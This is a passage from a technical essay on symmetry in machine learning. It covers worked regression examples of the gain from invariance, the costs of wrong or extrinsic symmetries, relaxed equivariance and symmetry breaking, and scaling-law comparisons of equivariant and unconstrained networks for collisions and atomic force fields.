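The middle term is zero because f̄ − t is constant on each orbit and r averages to zero there. The squared error of f is therefore the squared error of f̄ plus the mean of r². Under these conditions, averaging a trained model's outputs over the group never raises its expected squared error, and lowers it unless the model was already invariant.

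The assumption that all versions are equally likely matters. If a network is accurate only on upright photographs and nearly all test photographs are upright, averaging its predictions over four orientations mixes one good prediction with three bad ones.

### A regression on the ring

Suppose the four cells contain independent standard normal numbers, and the label is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance 1. If all four true weights are equal, the target is invariant to shifts.

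Ordinary least squares estimates the weights separately. The excess error, meaning the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise, is the expected squared distance between the estimated and true weights. With n > 5 samples, it is 1/(n − 5) per weight, or 4/(n − 5) in total. Averaging the predictor over shifts replaces each estimated weight with the mean of the four. The estimate can then be wrong in only one of the four independent directions, so the excess error falls to 1/(n − 5).

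With 20 samples the two errors are 4/15 and 1/15, about 0.267 and 0.067, and the gain is 0.2. This agrees with the theorem of Elesedy and Zaidi, which states that for d inputs, noise variance σ² and more than d + 1 samples,

expected gain = σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1).

Here dim A is the number of independent directions that averaging removes, which is 3 on the ring.

The gain depends on how many weights the symmetry removes, and the size of the group affects the gain only by changing that number. The group of all 24 reorderings of the four-cell ring has the same linear invariants as the group of four shifts, so it gives the same gain. A group that only flips the sign of one input removes one weight. For a shift-equivariant map from four cells to four, the symmetry removes 12 of the 16 weights, and the gain with 20 samples is 12/15 = 0.8.

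The gain also shrinks as the number of samples grows. With three to five samples it is infinite, because least squares is unstable when there are about as many samples as weights.

Fitting a symmetric model from the start can give slightly lower error than averaging afterwards. A regression on the sum of the cells estimates only one weight, and its excess error is 1/(n − 2), or 0.056 with 20 samples.

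*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (Elesedy, 2021) extends the result to kernel regression with a penalty on complexity. The guaranteed gain is again positive when the target is invariant, and with a fixed penalty the gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Elesedy expects the argument to carry over to very wide neural networks, whose predictions match those of a kernel method, but does not prove it.

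### The price of a wrong symmetry

Now suppose the true weights are (1.3, 0.7, 1.3, 0.7). Their mean is 1, so the best shift-invariant model has weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and an excess error of 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, whatever the value of n. The theorem no longer applies because it assumes a symmetric target, but the same calculation gives an excess error of 0.36 + 1/(n − 5) for the averaged model.

With 13 samples, the constrained fit has an error of 0.485, against 0.500 for ordinary least squares, so the constraint helps even though it is wrong. With 14 samples, the constrained fit's error is 0.471, against 0.444 for ordinary least squares, and the constraint continues to increase the error as samples are added. Building in a slightly wrong symmetry can therefore reduce error when data are scarce.

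The penalty can be much larger for classification. In a test on printed digits by Wang and colleagues, an invariant network confused sixes with nines. On handwritten digits, a network with the same invariance had more trouble with twos, scoring 91.8% against 98.6% for an ordinary network, because a vertical flip makes a 2 look like a 5.

Features that are equivariant but not invariant avoid this loss. Suppose a filter detects a loop with a tail in four orientations and gives (1,0,0,0) for a 6 and (0,0,1,0) for a 9. Taking the maximum gives an invariant feature, but it is 1 for both digits. A later layer can tell them apart by subtracting the third number from the first, which gives 1 for the 6 and −1 for the 9. That last layer is not symmetric, but the earlier ones still share their weights across orientations. An equivariant network loses the distinction only if its final step is invariant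 or its output rule is wrong for the task.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic

Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, distinguish three cases, which the same group's 2023 paper on error bounds then defined separately for each input x and transformation g:

- The symmetry is correct if gx also occurs in the data and its answer follows the model's rule.
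- It is incorrect if gx occurs but its answer breaks the rule.
- It is extrinsic if gx never occurs.

In digit classification, invariance to a half-turn is correct for a 0, which stays a 0, and incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9. It is extrinsic for a 4, because an upside-down 4 is not a digit, so one task can include all three cases.

Building in a symmetry forces errors on an otherwise flexible enough model only when the symmetry is incorrect for the task. In one robot simulation, some tasks were to stack a triangle on a cube, where mirroring the scene should mirror the action. The others were to push a red cube left and a yellow triangle right, where mirroring the scene should not change the direction of the push. A policy built to be equivariant to mirroring can't tell left from right, so it can succeed on at most half of the pushing tasks. If a fraction c of all the tasks is stacking,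 its success rate can't exceed 0.5 + 0.5c, and the measured rate followed that limit closely. An ordinary network's success rate stayed roughly constant as c varied.

Building in an extrinsic symmetry can reduce error. In the 2022 experiment, each pair of pictures showed three coloured ducks, with all the ducks rotated in the second picture by one of eight angles that the network had to identify. If the camera views the scene from the side, rotating the picture gives an image no camera would record, so invariance to image rotation is extrinsic. The equivariant network outperformed an ordinary one with a similar number of parameters in every extrinsic set-up, most clearly with little data. Adding rotated pictures to the ordinary network's training set nearly closed the gap.

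The researchers then reversed the sign of the angle whenever the yellow duck stood to the left of the orange one, which made the symmetry incorrect. The reversal doesn't change the labels for rotations of 0 and 180 degrees, but for the other six angles, half of each orbit now has the opposite label. A network with the symmetry built in can therefore reach an accuracy of at most 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%, and the ordinary network was more accurate.

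The 2023 paper shows that extrinsic symmetry can also do harm. Take four points in three dimensions, with (0,0,1) and (1,1,1) in one class and (0,1,−1) and (1,0,−1) in the other. The sign of the third coordinate separates the classes. Flipping that sign produces points that do not occur in the data, so the symmetry is extrinsic. But a linear classifier that is invariant to the flip must ignore the third coordinate, and no straight line separates (0,0) and (1,1) from (0,1) and (1,0).

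A robot test had the same structure. The two sides of the table had different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred. The mirror-equivariant policy could identify the sides only by learning which shades were on which side. It succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary network. No theory yet predicts which extrinsic symmetries will help. In these examples, they helped when the model's transformation resembled a real symmetry of the scene and hurt when it erased the feature that determined the answer.

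### Keeping part of a symmetry

The ring model can also be given partial symmetry. The weights (1.3, 0.7, 1.3, 0.7) stay the same under a shift by two, so the right group contains only that shift and the shift by zero. A model invariant to this group has two weights to estimate and no penalty, and its excess error is 2/(n − 5).

*Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (2026) describes a way to get such a model from a network built for the larger group. The network receives a second input, v, which has exactly the symmetry to be kept. On the ring, v = (1,0,1,0) will do. The function

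h(x,v) = 0.7 · (sum of x) + 0.6 · (x · v)

doesn't change when x and v shift together. Once v is fixed, h has the weights (1.3,0.7,1.3,0.7). Shifting x by two cells still changes nothing, because v is the same after that shift, but shifting x by one cell now matters.

Often nobody knows which part of a symmetry holds. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) summarises several methods for this case. Partial group convolutions use only some of the transformations, which suits digits because a 6 tilted by 20 degrees is still a 6, but one turned by 180 degrees becomes a 9. Residual pathways add a small unconstrained branch to an equivariant network, so the model can learn departures from exact symmetry.

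A residual pathway on the ring amounts to keeping a fraction λ of each estimated weight's deviation from the mean. The excess error is then

1/(n − 5) + (1 − λ)² · 0.36 + λ² · 3/(n − 5).

The first term is the error in the mean weight, the second comes from the part of the true deviation that the model leaves out, and the third comes from the noise it fits. The best choice is λ = 0.36 / (0.36 + 3/(n − 5)), which is about 0.52 for 14 samples. The table gives the excess error for each option.

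| Samples | No symmetry | All shifts | Residual pathway, best λ | Shift by two only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.560 | 0.425 | 0.400 |
| 13 | 0.500 | 0.485 | 0.309 | 0.250 |
| 14 | 0.444 | 0.471 | 0.284 | 0.222 |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.427 | 0.195 | 0.133 |
| 50 | 0.089 | 0.382 | 0.078 | 0.044 |

The residual pathway has lower error than both extremes at every sample size, though using the exact smaller group does better. The table somewhat overstates how well the residual pathway would do in practice, because the best λ depends on the true weights and a designer would have to estimate it.

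Relaxed group convolution loosens the weight sharing itself. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) replaces the single filter w with several filters w₁, w₂ and so on, and gives each a coefficient that may vary over the group:

output at g = sum over h of x(h) · sum over l of aₗ(h) · wₗ(g⁻¹h).

If its coefficients don't vary with h, a relaxed group convolution is an ordinary group convolution. More filters allow larger departures from symmetry. On the ring, one constant filter with the coefficients (1.3,0.7,1.3,0.7) reproduces the true weights. The coefficients repeat every two positions, which shows that the shift by two remains a symmetry and the shift by one doesn't. *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (2023) uses trained coefficients in this way to find where real systems break a symmetry, such as turbulent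 flow and crystals that change structure.

Earlier methods for relaxing an equivariance constraint required the designer to set a target level of relaxation, at least implicitly. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) instead learns how far to relax the constraint in each layer.

Relaxing the equivariance constraint can also help when the symmetry is exact, because the constraint can make a network harder to train. Several methods attach an unconstrained branch to every equivariant layer and phase it out before training ends. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* uses position inputs, which have a similar effect when used only in training and add almost no parameters or computation. The resulting networks matched or beat strictly equivariant ones.

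### Symmetric inputs

Even a correct symmetry causes trouble when the input itself is symmetric. If gx = x, then

ρ(g)f(x) = f(gx) = f(x),

so the output has every symmetry that the input has. The ring (3,1,3,1) looks the same after a shift by two, so every shift-equivariant map returns a list that also repeats after two cells. Asked to mark one of the two largest cells, the map can't return (1,0,0,0). If the training data mark either cell equally often, its best answer under squared error is (0.5,0,0.5,0).

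*Breaking the Symmetry* (2022) shows that a network equivariant to rotations and reflections can't give the two halves of a mirror-symmetric object different labels, such as "left wing" and "right wing". A physical system can also go from a symmetric state to a less symmetric one, as in some phase transitions, and an equivariant network can't predict just one of the possible outcomes.

Exactly symmetric inputs are rare among random numbers, but Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023) explain in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks* why they still matter. Graphs are discrete, so symmetric ones are common, and symmetric states often occur in physical data. A network can also create symmetry in its intermediate layers. For example, the ring (3,1,2,0) has no symmetry, but the filter "this cell minus the next" turns it into (2,−1,2,−3), and a ReLU turns that into (2,0,2,0), which repeats every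 two cells.

Nearly symmetric inputs are difficult as well. If f never magnifies a difference by more than a factor k, and ρ(g) preserves lengths, then

‖ρ(g)f(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ k ‖gx − x‖.

Shifting the input (3,1,3.01,1) by two cells changes it by only 0.014, but the correct output, which marks the largest cell, moves from (0,0,1,0) to (1,0,0,0), a change of 1.41. A network that marks the largest cell therefore needs a Lipschitz constant k of at least 100, which would make it very sensitive to noise.

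Features can gain symmetries that the input lacks, as when four arrows arranged in a cross add up to zero. In *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks*, Lin, Cen and colleagues (2026) prove that the type of feature sets a minimum for this increase. They give an algorithm to compute the minimum, so designers can choose features that avoid harmful increases.

### Breaking the tie

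The simplest remedy is to add random noise to the input, which makes it asymmetric. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh object that the inequality above then requires a lot of noise, which may hurt generalisation. They propose weakening the definition of equivariance instead. Their relaxed equivariance requires

f(gx) = g s f(x)

for some transformation s that leaves x unchanged. The map may now answer (1,0,0,0) for (3,1,3,1). For the shifted input (1,3,1,3) it must answer (0,1,0,0) or (0,0,0,1), so the answer still follows the input, up to a choice that the input does not determine. Their paper gives linear layers with this property but no experiments.

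Other methods leave the equivariant network unchanged and give it an extra input that breaks the tie. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, construct a set of such inputs from the symmetries of the original input and the desired output, so that the whole procedure remains equivariant. Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking*, draw the extra input at random. For (3,1,3,1), such a model can give (1,0,0,0) and (0,0,1,0) a probability of one half each. Each sample is asymmetric, but shifting the input shifts the output distribution in the same way. Lawrence and colleagues report significant improvements in generating and reconstructing graphs and in modelling grids of magnetic spins.

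### A comparison within one architecture

In *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested several of these options in one family of networks for 3D points. The first task was to label the parts of objects that all faced the same way in training. The second was to predict human movement from 200 training examples. They tested the networks on both tasks in the usual orientation and under random rotations.

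One version of the equivariant network also received a "global frame", a set of reference axes indicating which way the object faces. Another received the points' coordinates as plain numbers that don't turn with the object, which breaks equivariance. The table gives the overlap score for parts (higher is better) and the prediction error for movement (lower is better).

| Network | Parts, usual pose | Parts, rotated | Movement, usual pose | Movement, rotated |
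|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant to shifts only | 85.2 | 31.6 | 5.56 | 52.7 |
| Equivariant to shifts and rotations | 84.3 | 84.2 | 5.43 | 5.42 |
| The same plus a global frame | 85.4 | 85.4 | 5.73 | 5.73 |
| The same plus raw coordinates | 85.3 | 36.7 | 5.37 | 46.7 |

In the usual pose, full rotation equivariance lowered the score on parts by about one point, and adding either raw coordinates or the frame recovered it. Under rotation, adding raw coordinates lowered the score by 48 points, while adding the frame did not lower it. The frame turns with the object, so it has this advantage only if someone knows the object's orientation and supplies it.

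Vadgama and colleagues' movement results are mixed, although they conclude that a frame consistently improves performance. The frame raised the error from 5.43 to 5.73. When the network also received the body's velocities as arrows, the frame lowered the error from 4.77 to 4.69, a change smaller than the variation between runs.

A network in the same family used only distances between points, which made it invariant. It scored 79.1 on parts, but its error on movement exceeded 100 because its output couldn't rotate with the body.

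Rotation symmetry is exact for molecular properties. On the dipole moment (a measure of how unevenly charge is spread), the equivariant network had an error of 10.4, against 22.1 for a network equivariant only to shifts, although each pass through the data took about ten times as long. Adding raw coordinates changed the dipole error to 10.5 and lowered the error on two other properties by 3% and 5%. These changes were about as large as the variation between runs.

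## Does the advantage last as data and compute grow?

In the regression on the ring, the gain from a correct symmetry shrank as the number of samples grew, until it hardly mattered. Many researchers expect the same of large neural networks. With enough data, augmentation and computing power, a flexible network could learn the symmetry on its own, so its designers could use simpler and faster layers.

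But the ratio of the two errors on the ring never shrank, and the symmetric model always needed about a quarter as many samples as the other model to reach a given error. So whether the advantage of a built-in symmetry lasts depends on how the ratio of errors changes with scale.

### Head starts and exponents

The test loss of a large network often falls as a power of the computation C spent on training:

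L(C) = F / C^γ.

Taking logarithms gives log L = log F − γ log C, a straight line with slope −γ. If two architectures have the same γ but different F, their lines are parallel, and the one with the lower F keeps the same relative lead at every level of compute. If γ differs, the ratio of their losses changes as compute grows, and the architecture with the larger γ eventually has the lower loss, whatever the values of F.

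For example, suppose one model has γ = 0.25 and, at the same compute budget, half the loss of a second model with γ = 0.4. The first model needs 16 times as much computation to halve its loss, and the second needs about 5.7 times as much. The second model catches up once the budget has grown about 100 times, and leads after that.

### Colliding objects

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary Transformer with an equivariant one on simulated collisions. Each scene contains 3 to 10 solid objects with surfaces made of triangles. The network receives the objects' positions at two moments and predicts them at a third. Rotating the scene together with the direction of gravity rotates the correct answer, so the symmetry is exact. The training set had 400,000 simulated sequences of 96 steps each.

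The equivariant network, the Geometric Algebra Transformer, keeps the usual attention mechanism, but some of its features are blocks of 16 numbers that represent points, directions or movements and change by known rules when the input is rotated, reflected or shifted in space. Both networks treat each triangle as one token (one unit of input), ignore the order of the tokens and move each object as a rigid whole. The comparison is better controlled than most because the networks differ mainly in how they treat rotations, reflections and shifts.

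The researchers varied the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D, and fitted

L(N,D) = A/N^α + B/D^β.

Training takes C = ξND arithmetic operations, where ξ is about 6 for the ordinary network and 61 for the equivariant one, which uses each weight more often. The best division of a fixed budget between N and D satisfies αA/N^α = βB/D^β, because otherwise moving computation from one to the other would lower the loss. Solving for N and D gives the exponent for computation, γ = αβ/(α + β).

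| Network | Weights (α) | Training tokens (β) | Computation (γ) | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.909 | 0.379 | 0.268 | 1.03 / C^0.268 |
| Equivariant | 0.348 | 0.734 | 0.236 | 0.14 / C^0.236 |

The equivariant network had the lower loss at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. In the fitted curves, its loss was lower by a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget and 1.8 at the largest. The confidence intervals for the two values of γ overlap, so the lead may be constant or shrinking slowly, but it shows no sign of growing.

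In a second experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed training computation at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct training tokens from 2 million to 200 billion. On small datasets, the ordinary network did much worse than the equivariant one. Augmenting the data with randomly rotated and shifted copies closed this gap when training repeated a small dataset thousands of times. In a single pass through the largest dataset, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network still performed better. Augmentation therefore made up for a shortage of data but did not make the ordinary network use computation as efficiently as the equivariant one.

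These budgets are operation counts calculated from a formula, so they don't match real training time. The ordinary network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss, so a twofold lead in loss is substantial. But training time could differ by up to a factor of ten between two models with the same nominal budget, and the equivariant network used the graphics processors less efficiently. Most of its lead could disappear when measured in hours, unless someone writes faster code for it. The largest budget was also about a millionth of those used for the largest language models of the time.

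### Better exponents for force fields

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the choice of architecture changes γ in models that predict the energy of a molecule and the force on each atom. A common view is that it changes only F. They trained on 34 million electrically neutral molecules (about 920 million atoms) from the Open Molecules 2025 dataset, using each molecule once.

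They compared four message-passing networks:

- an unconstrained network, which receives the arrows between atoms as plain numbers,
- GemNet-OC, which uses only invariant distances, angles and twist angles,
- a version of E-GNN with several arrows per atom,
- eSEN, which uses features up to order 4.

The last column of the table, calculated from γ, gives the factor by which computation must grow to halve the loss.

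| Network | Weights (α) | Training atoms (β) | Computation (γ) | Growth needed to halve loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 | 132 |
| E-GNN, several arrows | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 55 |
| GemNet-OC, invariants | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 15 |
| eSEN, up to order 4 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 | 5.6 |

At 10¹⁷ operations, the fitted curves give a loss of 0.48 for the unconstrained network and 0.11 for eSEN, and the gap widens with more operations. Because equivariant layers often use graphics processors inefficiently, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time on identical hardware. The slopes were again better with low-order features than for the unconstrained network, and best with high-order features. A smaller comparison, on 4 million structures of more varied types, including biomolecules and metal complexes, gave a similar gap between eSEN and the unconstrained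 network.

The invariant network, GemNet-OC, scaled better than the equivariant E-GNN. Its messages combine four atoms, while E-GNN's combine two, so it receives relative poses that E-GNN must compute over several layers. It also received up to 50 neighbours per atom within 10 ångströms, compared with 30 within 6 ångströms for the other networks, which may account for part of its lead. In the fitted curves, GemNet-OC had a lower loss than eSEN below about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations and a higher loss above that.

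### Adding the symmetry to the loss

A designer who wants to keep a fast, unconstrained network can put the symmetry into the training objective instead. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a term that penalises errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule:

L_sym = average over the copies g of loss(f(gx), gy),

where y holds the correct energy and forces. The network then learned slightly more from each additional molecule, but gained less from each additional weight, and γ didn't change. Since every example now cost six times as much computation, the loss at a given budget was about 1.3 times higher (6^0.142).

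This result covers one kind of symmetry loss, which compares predictions with rotated targets and is therefore a form of augmentation. Other methods penalise deviations from equivariance directly. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried a penalty based on very small rotations, but training was unstable.

They also trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted and its loss stopped following the power law. Augmentation restored the original exponent of about 0.14, but eSEN also kept its exponent, so the gap between the two networks kept growing. As in the collision experiment, augmentation only substituted for fresh data.

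### Successful systems that learn rotation

Several leading systems nevertheless have no built-in rotation symmetry. AlphaFold 3 relies on augmentation instead. Brehmer and colleagues report that the designers of AlphaFold 3, and of a system that generates molecular shapes, found no benefit from equivariant architectures. AlphaFold 3's success shows that accurate structure prediction doesn't require built-in equivariance. But because AlphaFold 3 also differs from AlphaFold 2 in many other ways, its success doesn't show whether equivariance would help at a matched budget.

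The Orb force fields are also unconstrained. Their developers first train them to remove noise from atomic structures, then on energies and forces. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not study this kind of pretraining and say their scaling results are therefore not directly comparable with Orb's.

More detailed evidence comes from Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*. They explain why it is practical to learn some symmetries and not others by estimating how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need. They assume that predictions change noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström. For atoms up to 4 ångströms from the centre, covering all directions then takes

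4π · 4² / 0.1² ≈ 20,000

rotated copies. That is feasible for a large dataset, which already contains similar arrangements in many orientations. Learning that the order of 30 neighbouring atoms doesn't matter would take 30! copies, or about 10³². Almost every force field therefore builds in symmetry to reordering and to shifts in space, including those that leave rotation to the data.

The model, PET, has 730 million weights and was trained on three large collections of crystal structures. The table shows its results on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable materials, alongside those of two equivariant models. "Accuracy" is the share of materials correctly classified as stable or unstable. The other columns give errors in predicted heat conduction and atomic positions, so lower is better.

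| Model | Accuracy (%) | Heat-conduction error | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET, averaged over rotations | 97.7 | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| PET, no averaging | 97.5 | 0.119 | 0.070 |
| PET, forces predicted directly, averaged | 97.6 | 0.197 | 0.072 |
| eSEN | 97.7 | 0.170 | 0.061 |
| NequIP | 97.1 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

PET matched or beat the equivariant models, but it reached its best position error only by averaging its predictions over a set of rotations, which restores most of the symmetry at test time and takes extra computation. On SPICE, a set of small molecules and protein fragments, a smaller PET model had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven test subsets and lower force errors on five. It trained for three times as many passes, but Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total computation was about the same because each pass took less.

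The third row of the table concerns energy conservation. A simulation is guaranteed to conserve energy if the model computes forces as the slope of the energy. A model that predicts forces directly runs two to three times faster but loses this guarantee, and it did worse on heat conduction and positions. Bigi and colleagues recommend direct forces mainly for pretraining. In their experiments, enforcing energy conservation was worthwhile, but enforcing rotation symmetry was not.

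Leaving rotation symmetry out of a model has side effects. One crystal form of titanium is highly symmetric but unstable at low temperature. An exactly equivariant model keeps it in that form, because a symmetric input gives symmetric forces. PET's small errors pushed the atoms into a more stable arrangement. That can be useful, but it may cause errors in software that classifies crystals by their symmetry. When Bigi and colleagues used PET to relax about 257,000 structures, only 70% kept their original symmetry at the default tolerance of 0.01 ångström, and 88% did at 0.1.

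Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, removed even more structure by giving their Transformer raw coordinates and no list of neighbouring atoms. It first learns to predict rounded energies and forces, then exact ones. The attention between two atoms fell with distance r, roughly as 1/r² in early layers and 1/r in later ones, which resembles the laws for electrical force and energy. With the same data and matched training computation, a version with a billion weights was competitive with eSEN on energy and force errors.

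### Why the results conflict

The unconstrained exponent of 0.14 evidently does not apply to every network without built-in rotation symmetry, since the billion-weight Transformer should then have been far behind eSEN. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a simple message-passing network that got worse as they added layers. They also tried a plain Transformer, but its loss soon stopped improving. Kreiman and colleagues successfully trained a plain Transformer with a different procedure, so the earlier failure was not a limit of the architecture. PET also passes its messages through Transformer layers, which are much more flexible than the layers of the simple network.

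Another clue is that little of unconstrained models' loss comes from broken symmetry. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) splits these models' squared error into two parts, as Elesedy and Zaidi did. One part is the error that remains after averaging a model's predictions over all rotations. The other is the error that making the trained model perfectly equivariant would remove.

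Shen and colleagues measured this second part in a force field, a protein generator and a network that removes noise from 3D images of molecules. It fell to 2% of the loss or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, which took minutes. In the force field it fell to 0.1%, even with 500 training molecules, though with so few it rose again later. The protein generator was less equivariant at some stages of generation, where this part still made up about 6% of the loss after a million steps. They attribute the rapid fall to the loss surface for equivariance, which is much smoother than the one for the main task.

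The results of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh support the same conclusion. Averaging their unconstrained network over 32 rotations, which removes most of the error due to broken symmetry, barely improved its loss and left its exponent unchanged. Raising the highest order of eSEN's features from 2 to 4 improved its exponent, and symmetry alone can't explain this because both versions are exactly equivariant. The rotation group has only three dimensions, while a molecule of n atoms has about 3n coordinates, so removing the rotations hardly simplifies the problem.

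The most likely explanation is that eSEN's advantage comes mostly from its richer representation of directions, which makes each weight more effective, and that a sufficiently flexible unconstrained network can learn a similar one. Nobody has yet tested this by measuring the exponents of PET, the Transformer of Kreiman and colleagues, and eSEN on the same data with equally careful tuning.

Speed decides many practical cases. Shen and colleagues compare the loss due to broken symmetry with the efficiency gap, citing reports that rotation-equivariant networks run 10 to 100 times slower than unconstrained ones, partly because their code is less optimised. If broken symmetry accounts for 2% of an unconstrained network's loss but the network completes ten times as many training steps per hour, it will often perform better. For tasks with invariant answers, such as predicting a molecule's properties,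 the efficiency gap is small because distances and angles are quick to compute, and built-in symmetry is much less controversial. Chaitanya Joshi, in *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?* (2025), calls this a "hardware lottery", in which ideas succeed partly because they suit the available processors. Joshi expects generative models of molecules to move away from equivariance for this reason.

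Pretraining also favours unconstrained networks, because they have to learn the symmetry only once. Bigi and colleagues fine-tuned PET on a dataset more than 1,000 times smaller than the one it had trained on. Fine-tuning took 30 passes through the small dataset, compared with at least 700 when training from scratch, and halved the error. Augmentation or a built-in symmetry still matters for researchers with a small dataset and no suitable pretrained model.

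### Low loss and correct simulations

All these comparisons use prediction errors or benchmarks based on them, but scientists mostly use force fields to run long simulations. Ananth and Yue (2026) prove in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* that tiny errors in energy and force do not guarantee that a simulation visits each arrangement of atoms with the right frequency.

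A learned energy can be correct wherever the real atoms are likely to be but have a false valley elsewhere. Training data almost never fall in the valley, so the loss stays close to zero, but a simulation that starts there can stay trapped for a time that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Ananth and Yue construct a similar failure for simulations that start from training examples the model fits exactly. In another construction, even an infinitely long simulation gives the wrong frequencies.

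These are worst cases and do not imply that any existing force field fails. Under some extra assumptions, they also apply to models that respect every spatial symmetry, so built-in equivariance would not prevent them. Limiting the error everywhere does help, because if the learned energy is nowhere much lower than the true energy, there can be no deep false valley. Ananth and Yue call it an open question whether training without built-in physical constraints can be enough at large scale.
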